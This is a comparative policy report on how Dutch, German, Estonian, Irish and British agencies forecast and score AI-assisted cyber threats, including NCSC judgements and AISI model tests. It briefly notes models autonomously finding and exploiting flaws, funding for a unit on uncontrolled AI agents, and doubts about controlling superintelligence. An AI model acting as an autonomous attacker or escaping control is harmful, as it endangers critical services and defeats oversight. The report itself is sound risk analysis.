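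Dutch bodies disagree about whether AI is mainly an amplifier of old problems. The Cyber Security Council, an independent body that advises the cabinet, called AI-driven attacks a strategic threat in their own right, according to HCC's *AI als wapen bedreigt digitale veiligheid*. The Council considers the lack of Dutch expertise the biggest problem and wants teams of researchers and companies to compete to build it up. NCSC-NL's specialists took nearly the opposite view in July, writing that organisations that treat AI as a separate technical issue risk missing the main problem. On the Council's view the government should fund AI research, while on NCSC-NL's an organisation should first spend its money on updates and backups. NCSC-NL's advice is probably better for a single hospital or water company, which can't develop new methods of defence. The Council's argument applies better to the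 government, because no individual organisation has much reason to pay for knowledge that everyone would use.

### A risk analysis from 2022

The National Security Analysts Network (Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid) wrote the government-wide risk analysis, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), for NCTV. The network includes AIVD and MIVD, but also the national institute for public health and the environment, the research organisation TNO, the Clingendael institute for international relations and a firm of economists. These other members know about illness, technology and economic damage, so the network can consider the consequences of an attack as well as who might carry it out. No signatory of the joint statement has that range of expertise.

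The network's analysis dates from 2022, however, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in November of that year. In June 2026 the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed that the analysis, and the national security strategy for 2023–2029 that builds on it, remained the framework for the whole government. The analysis will be seven years old when the national security strategy ends in 2029.

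The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid has published an update on trends, *Verdieping op de Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024*, to help the government adjust how it carries out the strategy. In a letter to parliament about that work, the Dutch government reported that the network had seen a transition in four domains since 2022. This arrangement suits slow-moving risks, since a ministry can plan for years against one stable analysis. It suits AI less well, because the official view of AI's role in cyber attacks changed between December 2024 and November 2026, well within the life of a single strategy.

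| Dutch document | Age of the evidence | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis by Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid | Up to 2022 | Supports a strategy that runs to 2029 |
| AI analysis by AIVD, MIVD and NCTV | Up to 2024 | The coming years, with AI's full development decades away |
| Joint statement, as summarised by NCSC-NL | Not given | Not given |
| Cyber assessment by NCTV | August 2025 to August 2026 | "The coming years" |

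The document that covers the most definite future period relies on the oldest evidence. NCTV's newer assessment gives its period only as "the coming years". Its most quotable forecast is that a cyber incident that disrupts society is a matter of when, not if, but the forecast has no date, so no outcome could prove it wrong.

### Two German agencies, two warnings

Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV) and Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) both told the business newspaper Handelsblatt that they expected the cyber threat to get worse, according to Towfigh Nia's (2026) report for the Anadolu news agency on 3 August. BfV said that large-scale attacks were becoming easier and that AI could help attackers survey their targets, automate their work and expand it. BSI said that leading companies' models had shown great potential in 2025 for finding weaknesses and could now also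 exploit them independently. Both agencies also said that AI helps defenders.

BfV discussed operations and BSI discussed what the models can do to a system, which roughly matches the agencies' roles. Their agreement adds some confidence, but less than two separate investigations would, because both were commenting for the same article and may have drawn on the same information.

BSI added a qualification missing from the Dutch summary: high computing requirements and costs had so far limited criminals' access to the most powerful models, though it expected this barrier to fall as hardware became cheaper. This does not contradict the Dutch agencies, who were writing about ordinary models. They emphasised that the danger is already here, whereas BSI's comment suggests that part of it is still to come and gives readers a reason to watch hardware prices. Those prices matter most to criminals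 who run a model on their own machines. For someone who uses AI companies' products, as the Monterrey attacker did, the companies' prices and safeguards are a more important barrier.

In November BSI raised its threat level to "tense to critical". Its Cyber Index rose 92% in a year, from 124 to 238. This does not mean that Germany suffered almost twice as much harm, because the index may not change in proportion to the number of attacks or the damage they do. Nor can a single total show how much of the rise was due to AI. But if BSI calculates the index the same way each year, readers can see the direction and size of its changes and compare next year's figure with this one. NCTV describes the widening gap between threat and defences in words, so its judgement is harder to track.

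Germany has several bodies that could combine what its agencies know. The Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance (BBK) would be the natural agency to assess how long a town could manage without electricity after an attack. BfV, BSI, BBK and other agencies exchange information about attacks and coordinate their responses in the National Cyber Defence Centre, but each keeps its own legal powers. The chancellor and senior ministers decide on security policy in the National Security Council, which the government set up in 2025.

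In August, BfV and BSI each gave its own warning about AI, and they did not make a joint assessment. In Towfigh Nia's account, neither estimated what an AI-assisted attack would do to hospitals or water supplies. The Cyber Defence Centre has the right members for a joint assessment, because intelligence, cyber security and civil protection all meet there, and the Council has the authority to ask for one. Regular meetings can improve each agency's judgement without producing a shared assessment that outsiders can read.

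### When one message is enough

A joint statement is most useful to someone who has little time and a simple decision to make. The director of a Dutch hospital, for example, doesn't need to know whether the police find AI less revolutionary than the NCTV does, because both would tell her to install updates and test the backups. The seven signatures also make it harder for her to dismiss the advice as one agency's attempt to get a bigger budget.

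The seven signatures are weaker as evidence, because they show only that every agency could accept the wording, not that all seven reached the same conclusion independently. Wording is easier to accept when it contains no probabilities, dates or named attackers. The signatories differ on questions such as how much skill an attacker needs and whether ordinary models can support an advanced attack, and on those questions the statement can't help a reader who has to choose between several expensive defences.

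Agencies can write jointly without this loss. In 2024, AIVD, MIVD and NCTV covered dependence, discrimination and biological weapons, and said where they saw no substantial threat yet. The September statement leaves out much more because it is three pages long and written for directors. The agencies could have kept one message and added an appendix with the remaining disagreements and a period for each forecast.

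The Dutch agencies lost little by issuing a joint statement because they also kept publishing separately. The October warning about China and NCTV's November assessment supplied much of the detail that the statement lacked. The German agencies didn't have to agree on wording, and BSI's point about costs reached the public intact, but readers had to piece together the whole picture from two agencies' comments in a newspaper. Unlike the work of a standing joint body such as Britain's AI Threat Assessment Centre, the Dutch statement was a single publication, so nobody has to revise it when the next generation of models comes out.

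## Government-wide risk assessments in Estonia and Ireland

Estonian officials, unlike the signatories of the Dutch statement, must check at least once a year whether their national risk assessment is still up to date. Estonia's Government Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, combines the work of intelligence services, cyber specialists, ministries and local governments into one assessment. It covers dangers ranging from invasion to animal disease. In Ireland, two departments each produce a government-wide risk assessment, and both call it the National Risk Assessment.

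### One Estonian assessment, many contributors

The Government of Estonia's regulation *Üleriigilise riskianalüüsi koostamiseks vajalike andmete loetelu, analüüsi koostamise nõuded ja kord* (2024) requires the yearly check. The version adopted in December 2024 also required the Government Office to produce a completely new analysis at least every four years. It divided the dangers into ten groups, none of which was AI, and named the bodies responsible for each. The ministries of economic affairs, defence and the interior shared responsibility for cyber threats.

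Specialist agencies supply much of the content of Estonia's risk assessment. According to the Government Office of Estonia's *Methodology*, the Foreign Intelligence Service assesses military threats, the Information System Authority (RIA) analyses cyber threats and the Rescue Board studies the causes of fires. All 79 local governments report on dangers to heating, water, sewage and local roads. The Government Office could therefore use one process to find out who might attack a waterworks, how they might get in and what the town would lose. But none of the contributors named in the *Methodology* is an AI institute.

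The Government Office grades likelihood on a five-step scale. Each grade has two definitions, and a danger qualifies by meeting either one. The last column below converts the second definition into the chance that the danger occurs in the next two years. This chance is 1 − e^(−2/T), assuming that the period in the definition is an average wait of T years and that the danger stays constant.

| Grade | Chance of a crisis within two years | Or a crisis within | Two-year chance implied by that wait |
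|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable | 0–20% | More than 20 years | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 10–20 years | 10–18% |
| Likely | 41–60% | 5–10 years | 18–33% |
| Very likely | 61–80% | 1–5 years | 33–86% |
| Definite | 81–100% | Less than a year, or already happening | Over 86% |

On this reading, the two definitions conflict in the middle of the scale, so two agencies could use the same word for quite different probabilities. A crisis that experts expect in about seven years is "likely" by the second definition but "unlikely" by the first, because its chance of happening within two years is only about 25%.

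The lowest grade is also very wide. If AI raised the chance of a severe attack from 3% to 18%, the attack would still be graded "improbable". On the British scale, a 3% chance already scores 3 out of 5. The Government Office tells readers to consider trends and consequences as well as likelihood. But it judges the consequences from the most likely crisis scenarios, so a rare but very damaging use of AI could get little attention there too.

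### The cyber forecast and the evidence about AI

The Government Office of Estonia's *Risks* rates a successful cyberattack that would significantly affect defence, internal security, vital services and government as "likely" within two years, and says the likelihood has risen since the previous assessment. Officials last updated the entry on cyber threats on 11 November 2025, so the forecast presumably runs until about November 2027. Because the entry gives a two-year period, "likely" most naturally means a 41–60% chance.

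The Government Office writes that attacks are constant but that, thanks to protective measures, none has had a major impact so far. The assessors therefore can't have reached a figure near 50% by counting past cases. They point to Russia's war against Ukraine, attacks through suppliers, and equipment from hostile countries, but don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

AI appears in the entry mainly in connection with fraud. Cyber incidents with a real effect nearly doubled in 2024, from 3,314 to 6,515, and about two-thirds were mass attacks such as phishing and fraud. The Government Office attributes the rise largely to criminals' use of "artificial intelligence and other automated tools", but does not separate the effect of AI from that of the other tools. AI helps criminals write more convincing messages and send more of them.

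Most of the entry's evidence about AI is about people losing money, although its forecast concerns the functioning of the state. More fraud is weak evidence that somebody will disable a vital service. Other figures fell in 2024, including the number of critical incidents, according to the assessment's general section, the Government Office of Estonia's *Social cohesion*. RIA's incident-response team recorded only about ten ransomware cases, fewer than in previous years, though some victims don't report them. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic, became more numerous, but the share that had an effect fell from about a third in 2022 to 18%. These figures don't refute the forecast, since a hostile state could keep its best tools for a crisis.

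The general section covers more of what AI could do. It notes that openly available models are not far behind the most advanced ones and that AI can automate cybercrime. It also mentions the possible emergence of "autonomous superintelligence" and doubts about whether people could control it. None of these passages has a likelihood grade. The cyber entry mentions superintelligence again, directly after a figure for daily losses to fraud, but assigns no ministry or countermeasure to it.

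The Government Office of Estonia's complete collection, *Risks* (2025), lists AI-made deepfakes under hostile intelligence services, where the forecast covers "the course of the year". The forecast for a military attack covers only 2025, and the one for sabotage covers two years. The date on an entry doesn't reliably show how recent its evidence is. Officials updated the military entry in November 2025, but it still describes a Russian exercise of September 2025 as upcoming.

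Within months, RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026) reported 10,185 incidents in 2025, 56% more than in 2024 if both counts use the same definition. By June 2026 the head of RIA had also co-written *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a white paper from the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs. The white paper argues that AI has made attacks cheaper, faster and easier to scale up, and that the time available to patch a newly disclosed flaw has fallen "from months to days". It calls for defenders to have legal authority in advance so that they can act as fast as attackers. A white paper argues for policies, and one co-author runs the public-sector business of a software company, so some emphasis is to be expected. Still, the head of the agency that supplies Estonia's cyber analysis now publicly describes a faster-moving danger than the national assessment does.

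### Two Irish assessments with one name

The Department of the Taoiseach, the Irish prime minister's department, surveys broad strategic risks, from housing to armed conflict. The Department of Defence assesses emergencies that might need a national response. The OECD has described how both processes work.

Ireland introduced the Taoiseach's assessment in 2014, after the financial crisis, partly to guard against groupthink. Officials from all departments draft a list of risks, and then the public, businesses, trade unions and members of parliament can comment on it. The published report doesn't rank the risks, recommend measures or make anyone responsible for them.

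The defence assessment follows a three-year cycle and is closer to emergency planning. Departments submit the risks they think could cause a national emergency, and groups of experts rate each one for likelihood and impact, along with their confidence in the rating, which reflects how much good data they have. The latest edition came out in March 2024. That month, *‘Mass influx’ of refugees due to European war seen as potential risk* (The Irish Times, 2024) reported a worst-case scenario of a simultaneous attack on both gas pipelines from the UK to Ireland, which has no gas storage of its own.

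Each process draws on the other. The defence planners check the Taoiseach's list for strategic risks that could become national emergencies. Their findings then contribute to the Taoiseach's assessment, whose steering group includes every department. In principle, an AI risk could first appear on the Taoiseach's list as a general concern, become a rated scenario in the defence assessment, and return to the Taoiseach's next list with better evidence.

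The 2023 edition of Ireland's broad list warned that AI might spread conspiracy theories, reshape jobs and create political instability, according to Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023). The Department of the Taoiseach's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" as a technological risk, separately from "Cybersecurity and Data". An attack like the one in Monterrey belongs under both headings, but the assessment names no owner for either, so it doesn't settle who should study the overlap.

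The four top risks in the defence assessment are a pandemic, a cyber attack, drug-resistant infection and disruption to a critical supply chain, so AI isn't among them. It could enter the defence process as a driver of those risks, or as an "emerging" risk in its own right. The planners define emerging risks as not yet ready for full assessment but likely to appear in the medium to long term, and they don't rate them for likelihood or impact. The OECD objects that this definition confuses "emerging" with "delayed", and that a risk could emerge within days. That criticism applies well to AI, because a single model release can change what an attacker is able to do.

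Other Irish bodies assess parts of the same danger. Ireland's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, published its *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) because so much had changed since its first one in 2022. The Defence Forces warned in their own confidential assessments that the lack of a national security strategy would lead to an "incoherent military defence", according to The Irish Times' *State’s ability to defend itself compromised by lack of security strategy* (2026).

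Meanwhile, the government did not publish the broad assessment in 2025, the first gap since 2014 apart from pandemic disruption, as The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026) reported. The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, told parliament that the September 2024 edition "remains valid today" and that he intended to produce another later in 2026. No new edition had appeared by October, according to The Irish Times' *No national risk assessment published for more than two years* (2026).

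Martin defended the document by saying that it doesn't replace departments' detailed work. That is true, but the defence planners use it too. If they keep to their three-year cycle, their next edition is due around March 2027. Unless a new broad list appears first, they will have to start from the existing one, which will be two and a half years old by then. Irish law requires neither assessment, although EU rules require the results of the defence planners' assessment.

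### What the OECD found about risks that cross departments

In *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, the OECD studied Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States. For Ireland, it used a questionnaire, interviews with officials and government documents, then rated the country on a seven-step framework. Across the four countries, it found that scattered authority and different assessment methods made coordination harder. In the United States, even the update cycle varies between assessments.

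Ireland did best on the first step, identifying emerging risks, for which it got the top rating, "leading". The OECD thought that having two processes with different methods gave officials more chances to notice something new. Ireland scored lower on later steps, and its exercises for emerging risks were only "nascent". One official asked the interviewers how to run an exercise for an emerging risk.

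Ireland uses a lead-department model, in which one department is responsible for each listed risk. Its emergency framework names 50 types of emergency and divides them among eight departments. The OECD found that Ireland lacks a standard procedure for emerging risks that cross departments, which may leave nobody accountable for them. The expert groups each look for new risks within their own speciality, so they could all miss a risk that falls between specialities.

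Nobody checks the departments' contributions against a common standard. An official told the OECD that "we don't have reach inside in the departments" to see how they forecast emerging risks or how much expertise they have. The study relies on a small number of interviews and isn't specifically about AI, but the officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own system.

Ireland changed part of this process in June 2024, when departments began using a common template to report on emerging risks. An official said that they now report at each meeting of the government's emergency-planning task force. They can drop a risk, keep watching it or move it into the formal assessment, so an AI risk doesn't have to wait three years. But a department has to notice the risk first, and another public servant said that not all departments routinely look for early signs.

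### Whether one process is enough

Estonia has much of what the OECD found missing in Ireland: one office in charge, named ministries for each danger and a legal deadline. Its regulation also requires contributors to analyse how dangers affect one another. But when a single process produces one document, disagreements between contributors can remain within it, where they are harder to see. The Estonian cyber entry describes criminals' use of AI as widespread and a main cause of more fraud. The sabotage entry discusses hackers breaking into the systems that manage undersea cables but doesn't mention AI. Both entries may be right, but a reader can't tell whether the sabotage entry omits AI because its contributors found it unimportant or because they didn't consider it.

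The Government Office could address this without changing the regulation, which lets it set the starting points for the analysis with the ministries and give contributors guidelines. It could tell all contributors what to assume about the skill of an attacker with a commercial AI model, today and in two years. Israeli ministries already use common reference scenarios to plan for emergencies in general. But a mistaken assumption would then affect every entry, so the guidelines would need a range of possibilities and a review date.

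Agreeing on numbers might be difficult. Magnus Kont, who coordinates the national analysis at the Government Office, told the Estonian Academy of Sciences' cyber-security commission in February 2026 that risk assessment isn't an exact art and that grading on a scale from 1 to 5 is very hard. *Teaduste akadeemia küberturvalisuse komisjoni koosoleku protokoll* (2026), the minutes of the meeting, also describes a simple way to test whether assessors understand a scale the same way. The chairman asked members to invent incidents of a given severity and then compared their answers. Ministries could run this test with AI-assisted attacks before they submit their grades.

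The same commission was preparing to score two harms from AI that involve no attacker. One was a state service that gives people on low incomes AI-generated information in place of some legal aid, and the other was a decline in independent thinking among pupils who use language models. These would be easy to miss in a national assessment that discusses AI mostly under cyber threats.

A shared assumption also becomes outdated. A capability that doubled every year would grow eightfold over Ireland's three-year cycle and sixteenfold over the four years that Estonia allows between full analyses. Estonia's yearly check would reduce the gap, but only if officials update the evidence. The Government Office publishes its assessment online as separate entries and can revise it whenever it finds this necessary, so it could update the cyber forecast after a major model release and leave floods and animal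 disease for the next full edition.

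## The United Kingdom's cyber forecasts, model tests and national risk register

Before the UK had an AI Threat Assessment Centre, three bodies assessed AI for different purposes. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how attackers would use it, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what new models could do, and the Cabinet Office ranked the emergencies that AI might make more likely or more severe. The NCSC's forecasts are the easiest of these assessments to check, because each has an end year and most judgements use words with fixed numerical meanings.

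The probability terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts share. A "remote chance" means at most about 5%, "unlikely" roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

### Three forecasts, each about two years long

The first forecast, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared on 24 January 2024. Its main judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving techniques that attackers already used. The NCSC then estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each of five stages of an attack. It expected the largest gain for novices, who would get much better at phishing and stealing passwords, though from a low base. It expected the smallest gain in "lateral movement", or spreading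 through a network after breaking in, where AI would help states and organised criminals only minimally and novices not at all.

More advanced uses, such as generating malware that gets past security filters, would need good training data, expertise and money, and the NCSC thought them unlikely before 2025. It also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period, and said officials should keep this assumption under review. But its glossary defined transformative AI as a system with a transformative impact on society, and gave artificial general intelligence as an example. A model could become a very good hacker without meeting that definition, so the forecast could become outdated even if the assumption held.

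The NCSC's second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, shifted the emphasis from deceiving people to attacking software. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it in May 2025, called it a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The NCSC judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in code. The forecast also covered attacks on organisations' own AI systems, which the NCSC had left out in 2024. These systems increasingly connect to company data and industrial equipment, so an attacker who manipulates an AI system may be able to reach the data and equipment too.

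In the second forecast, the NCSC also judged that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or did not change. This condition is useful because it shows readers which part of the outcome depends on them, but it also makes the forecast hard to score, since defences always change somewhat and the NCSC did not define how much change would count.

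The NCSC released the third set of judgements in stages during 2026. In June its chief executive, Richard Horne, announced one about old technology in critical infrastructure in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. The agency published others in its annual review on 3 November, and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) set out its projections to 2028 in full. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

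| Published | Judgement | Term | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More attacks, with more impact, over two years | Almost certain | Serious incidents rose at first; AI's share unknown |
| January 2024 | Advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Apparently right |
| January 2024 | AI helps attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner | Highly likely | The interval shortened; AI's share unknown |
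| May 2025 | The interval shortens further because of AI | Almost certain | The interval shortened again; AI's share unknown |
| May 2025 | A divide between systems that keep pace and those that don't | Almost certain | Right, by the NCSC's own account |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Open |
| June 2026 | Attackers use AI against known flaws in old critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
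| November 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |

### Which judgements came true

The forecast of more attacks should be the easiest to check, and the first year of figures seems to support it. According to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* (2025), the NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Eighteen of these, almost 50% more than in the previous year, were "highly significant", meaning that they could have seriously affected essential services.

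The number of nationally significant incidents fell to 80 the following year, as ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reported. The total number of incidents that the NCSC helped with fell much less, from 429 to 337, if those two counts are comparable, so the nationally significant share dropped from about 48% to 24%. Attacks may have become less serious, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies them. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that Horne had spoken earlier in 2026 of four nationally significant incidents a week, or about 200 a year, which is hard to reconcile with 80.

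None of these figures shows how many of the attackers used AI. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that more numerous, complex and damaging operations would indicate that attackers had harnessed it. That is a poor test, because incidents can also increase when a hostile state becomes more aggressive, and the fall in 2026 surely doesn't mean that attackers gave AI up. Horne clearly did not see the fall as good news. At the launch of the review he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

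The NCSC's judgements about speed were more accurate. In January 2024 it wrote that the time between a security update and the first attacks on systems without it was already falling. By May 2025 that time had shrunk to days, and in November 2026 the Dutch coordinator NCTV put the time from a flaw's discovery to its misuse at a few hours. The NCTV's figure does not come from the UK, and faster criminals would shorten the interval even without AI, but the trend matched what the NCSC had expected with its highest degree of confidence.

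The judgement that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 also looks right. In December 2024 the Dutch services could not yet clearly see AI's influence on cyber attacks, even though they had access to secret information. The NCSC's expectation that AI would mostly improve existing techniques has stayed accurate for longer. Most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak passwords and deception, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. Horne likewise blamed the coming rise in incidents on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long.

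The 2024 estimates for individual stages of an attack now look less accurate. The NCSC expected AI to give most capable attackers minimal help with building tools and moving through a network. In the Monterrey case, at the end of the two-year period, a commercial model helped the attacker considerably with both. This is only one case, nobody has established how skilled the attacker was, and the attempt to reach the control systems failed.

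The NCSC also seems to have misjudged who would produce the most capable systems. In May 2025 it expected only highly capable states to harness AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It wrote that AI would highly likely help attackers find "zero-days", flaws that have no fix yet, if they could adapt models or build their own systems for the purpose. Eleven months later, Jarvis (2026) said in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of zero-days in testing, including some that human experts had missed for over two decades. Anthropic, a commercial company, had built this capability without a state programme behind it. The forecast may still be right about who can use such a capability, as long as companies restrict access, but access can change much faster than a state can assemble experts and data. The NCSC did warn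 in the same document that "technical surprise is likely".

The forecast about fully automated attacks is still unresolved. AISI has since watched models complete whole simulated attacks on undefended networks, and Norway's NSM cited a largely automated Chinese operation, but none of these was an advanced attack on a real, defended target with no skilled person involved. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" means to the beginning or the end of that year. Even if such an attack took place, it would not by itself prove the forecast wrong, because events that analysts call "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten.

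### How the probability terms reached readers

A fixed scale helps only if its terms reach the reader unchanged, and several did not. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quoted Horne's June judgement as "highly likely". *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), published by RUSI, which hosted the lecture, has "likely" and adds that attackers will exploit old technology "at scale". ITPro's version means a chance of at least 80%, and a single attack could fulfil it. RUSI's version allows for a chance as low as 55% but requires many attacks. A power company could reasonably spend quite different amounts depending on which it read.

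The same thing happened in November. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reported the ransomware judgement as "highly likely", while techUK wrote that AI-powered malware "will likely" feature in such an attack. Eastern Eye also wrote that Russia and China were highly likely to use AI more routinely by 2028. techUK wrote that states would "be able to use" it, although they already could.

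The NCSC has also overstated one of its own forecasts in a press release. Its May 2025 assessment said there was "a risk" that AI developers would put fast releases ahead of security, but the press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, said they would "almost certainly" do so. The change is substantial because the NCSC defines "almost certainly" as 95% or more, and most journalists start from the press release.

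Another problem with the ransomware forecast is that the NCSC would have to decide what counts as "AI-powered" malware. A criminal who asks a chatbot to tidy up some code has used AI, but a hospital director reading the warning would probably imagine something else. Malware that contacts a model during the attack and rewrites itself, which the NCTV in the Netherlands has already described, would be a clearer case.

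### What AISI tests

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its parent department, DSIT, explained the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on serious risks to security, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

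It is less clear how much this changed in practice. The technology secretary at the time, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The change did mean that British officials would have to look outside AISI for evidence on discrimination by AI systems, which the Dutch services had included in their 2024 analysis. The announcement also tied the institute more closely to the security agencies. It would work with the NCSC, the defence ministry's science laboratory and a separate laboratory for AI security research, and set up the team on criminal misuse that it shares with the Home Office.

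AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. In the first, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system, for example by breaking into a website or working out how a program functions. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed experts on over a third of them. In the second kind, called a cyber range, the model starts with access to a simulated company network, which nobody defends, and has to carry out a long attack from there.

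AISI tests some models both before and after release. After the institute reported on an early version of Mythos Preview, the model's developer gave it access to a newer version, which did better. AISI concluded in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that a notable jump in capability doesn't always need a new model release. A government that checked each model only once, before launch, would therefore miss some of these changes.

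The results are also easy to overinterpret. AISI points out that its small tasks cover only some of the skills needed for a real attack, and that its tests don't show how a model would do against a defended system. But AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each small task, to keep results comparable over time, and this makes the newest models look weaker than they are. So the tests probably understate what a well-funded attacker could get from a model, but give little indication of how often the attacker would succeed against an organisation with good defences.

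### How the results travel

Ministers and company directors can hear about a new model within weeks of its announcement. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026. By 22 April, according to Jarvis, AISI had tested it, and he and the technology secretary had sent businesses a public letter with specific steps to improve their security.

AISI normally reaches businesses through the NCSC. It measures the rate of AI progress to help governments prepare, then works with the NCSC and similar organisations, which publish the advice. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI, for example to make systems harder to attack. In a pilot that techUK describes, the NCSC used advanced models to search government code and found hundreds of potential weaknesses.

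The tests' effect on the forecasts is harder to see. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment draws on classified intelligence, industry, academic work and open sources, but doesn't mention AISI. The NCSC may well have seen the institute's results, but readers can't tell whether a particular "highly likely" rests on a measured improvement in models, on intelligence about attackers or on both. This matters when the measurements change, as they did between November 2025 and February 2026, when AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to under five. Outsiders can't tell which of the NCSC's judgements about the period to 2027 this should have altered, and the NCSC did not publish another full assessment until the autumn.

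In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also announced a centre of excellence for AI and cyber security, which the NCSC will run in Manchester, and £40 million for a unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents. More money for testing should produce better evidence about models, but it doesn't determine who will turn that evidence into probabilities that planners can use.

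### AI in the risk register

The Cabinet Office needs such probabilities for its classified National Security Risk Assessment and the public National Risk Register. Officials score a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. They choose it by considering the forms the event could take, discarding those too improbable to plan for and keeping the worst of the rest.

A scenario of this kind is a planning tool, not a prediction. It gives local councils a rough estimate of how many people might need water or shelter, so that they can prepare for something definite. Its quality depends on where officials draw the line between "worst" and "too improbable", and AI can move that line. If AI only makes a familiar attack more frequent, officials should raise the scenario's likelihood score. But if AI makes a worse attack plausible, such as one on several power companies at once, they have to write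 a new scenario rather than just rescore the old one.

AI's own evolving impact has no likelihood or impact score because it is a chronic risk. The register does score emergencies that AI could worsen, including the new scenario for water and separate ones for cyber attacks on sectors such as electricity, health care and telecommunications. AI can affect a score only if the people responsible for these scenarios consider it when they estimate the likelihood.

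The NCSC judges it 80–90% likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Officials can't simply copy that figure into the register, because they need the chance of an attack severe enough to match the register's scenario. Suppose there is an 85% chance of exactly one such ransomware attack, no chance of more, and one such attack in thirty would cause an outage on the scale of the scenario. The chance of that outage is then 0.85 ÷ 30, or about 3%, which scores 3 out of 5. If one attack in ten were that severe, the chance would be 8.5% and the score 4. The score therefore depends on the proportion of attacks that are severe enough, which neither the NCSC's forecast nor AISI's tests provide. That proportion depends largely on backups, spare parts and staff who can run equipment by hand, and the ministries and operators know most about these.

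The register treats cyber attacks as risks to be compared with other risks. According to The Record, Horne argued in his June lecture that cyber security should be a "contest" with opponents rather than a "risk" to manage and tolerate, and that organisations should judge themselves only by how they compare with those opponents. The NCSC's own guidance had used the language of risk management for years. Horne has a point, because attackers, unlike floods, react to defences, so a fixed two-year probability can be wrong as soon as either side changes its methods. But treating cyber security as a contest doesn't give a government the common measure it needs to divide money between cyber attacks, floods and pandemics.

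### The House of Lords on short assessment periods

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report published in December 2021, criticised the government's methods of assessing risk. The committee found the two-year period then used for every risk too short, and thought the process gave too little weight to slow-moving risks and to very unlikely but extremely damaging events. Such events are the easiest to neglect when the period is short. Something with a 1% chance of happening in any given year has only about a 2% chance of happening within two years but nearly 10% within ten, so a minister who sees only the two-year figure can easily leave it to a successor.

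The government has since met part of this criticism by assessing accidents and natural disasters over five years and by analysing chronic risks. It still assesses malicious risks over two years. These risks change quickly, which is a good reason not to publish a precise ten-year probability of an AI-assisted attack, but a weaker reason not to publish even a rough range. The NCSC's public forecasts do not fill this gap, because they also extend only about two years.

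### What the pandemic showed about lead departments

Britain, like Ireland, uses a lead-department model for good practical reasons. The health ministry knows how many intensive-care beds there are, and the energy ministry talks to the power companies every week. Each also controls a budget and has legal powers that the Cabinet Office lacks. The model works best when the damage stays mainly within one ministry's field.

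Covid-19 did not fit within one department's responsibilities. The Department of Health and Social Care led on pandemics, but it did not run schools or borders, and it could not decide who would pay the wages of people who had to stay at home. The scenarios in the 2017 public register did not fit Covid-19 well either. The register had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, and one for a new infectious disease, with up to 100. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and more than 200,000 people in the UK have died with it recorded on their death certificates.

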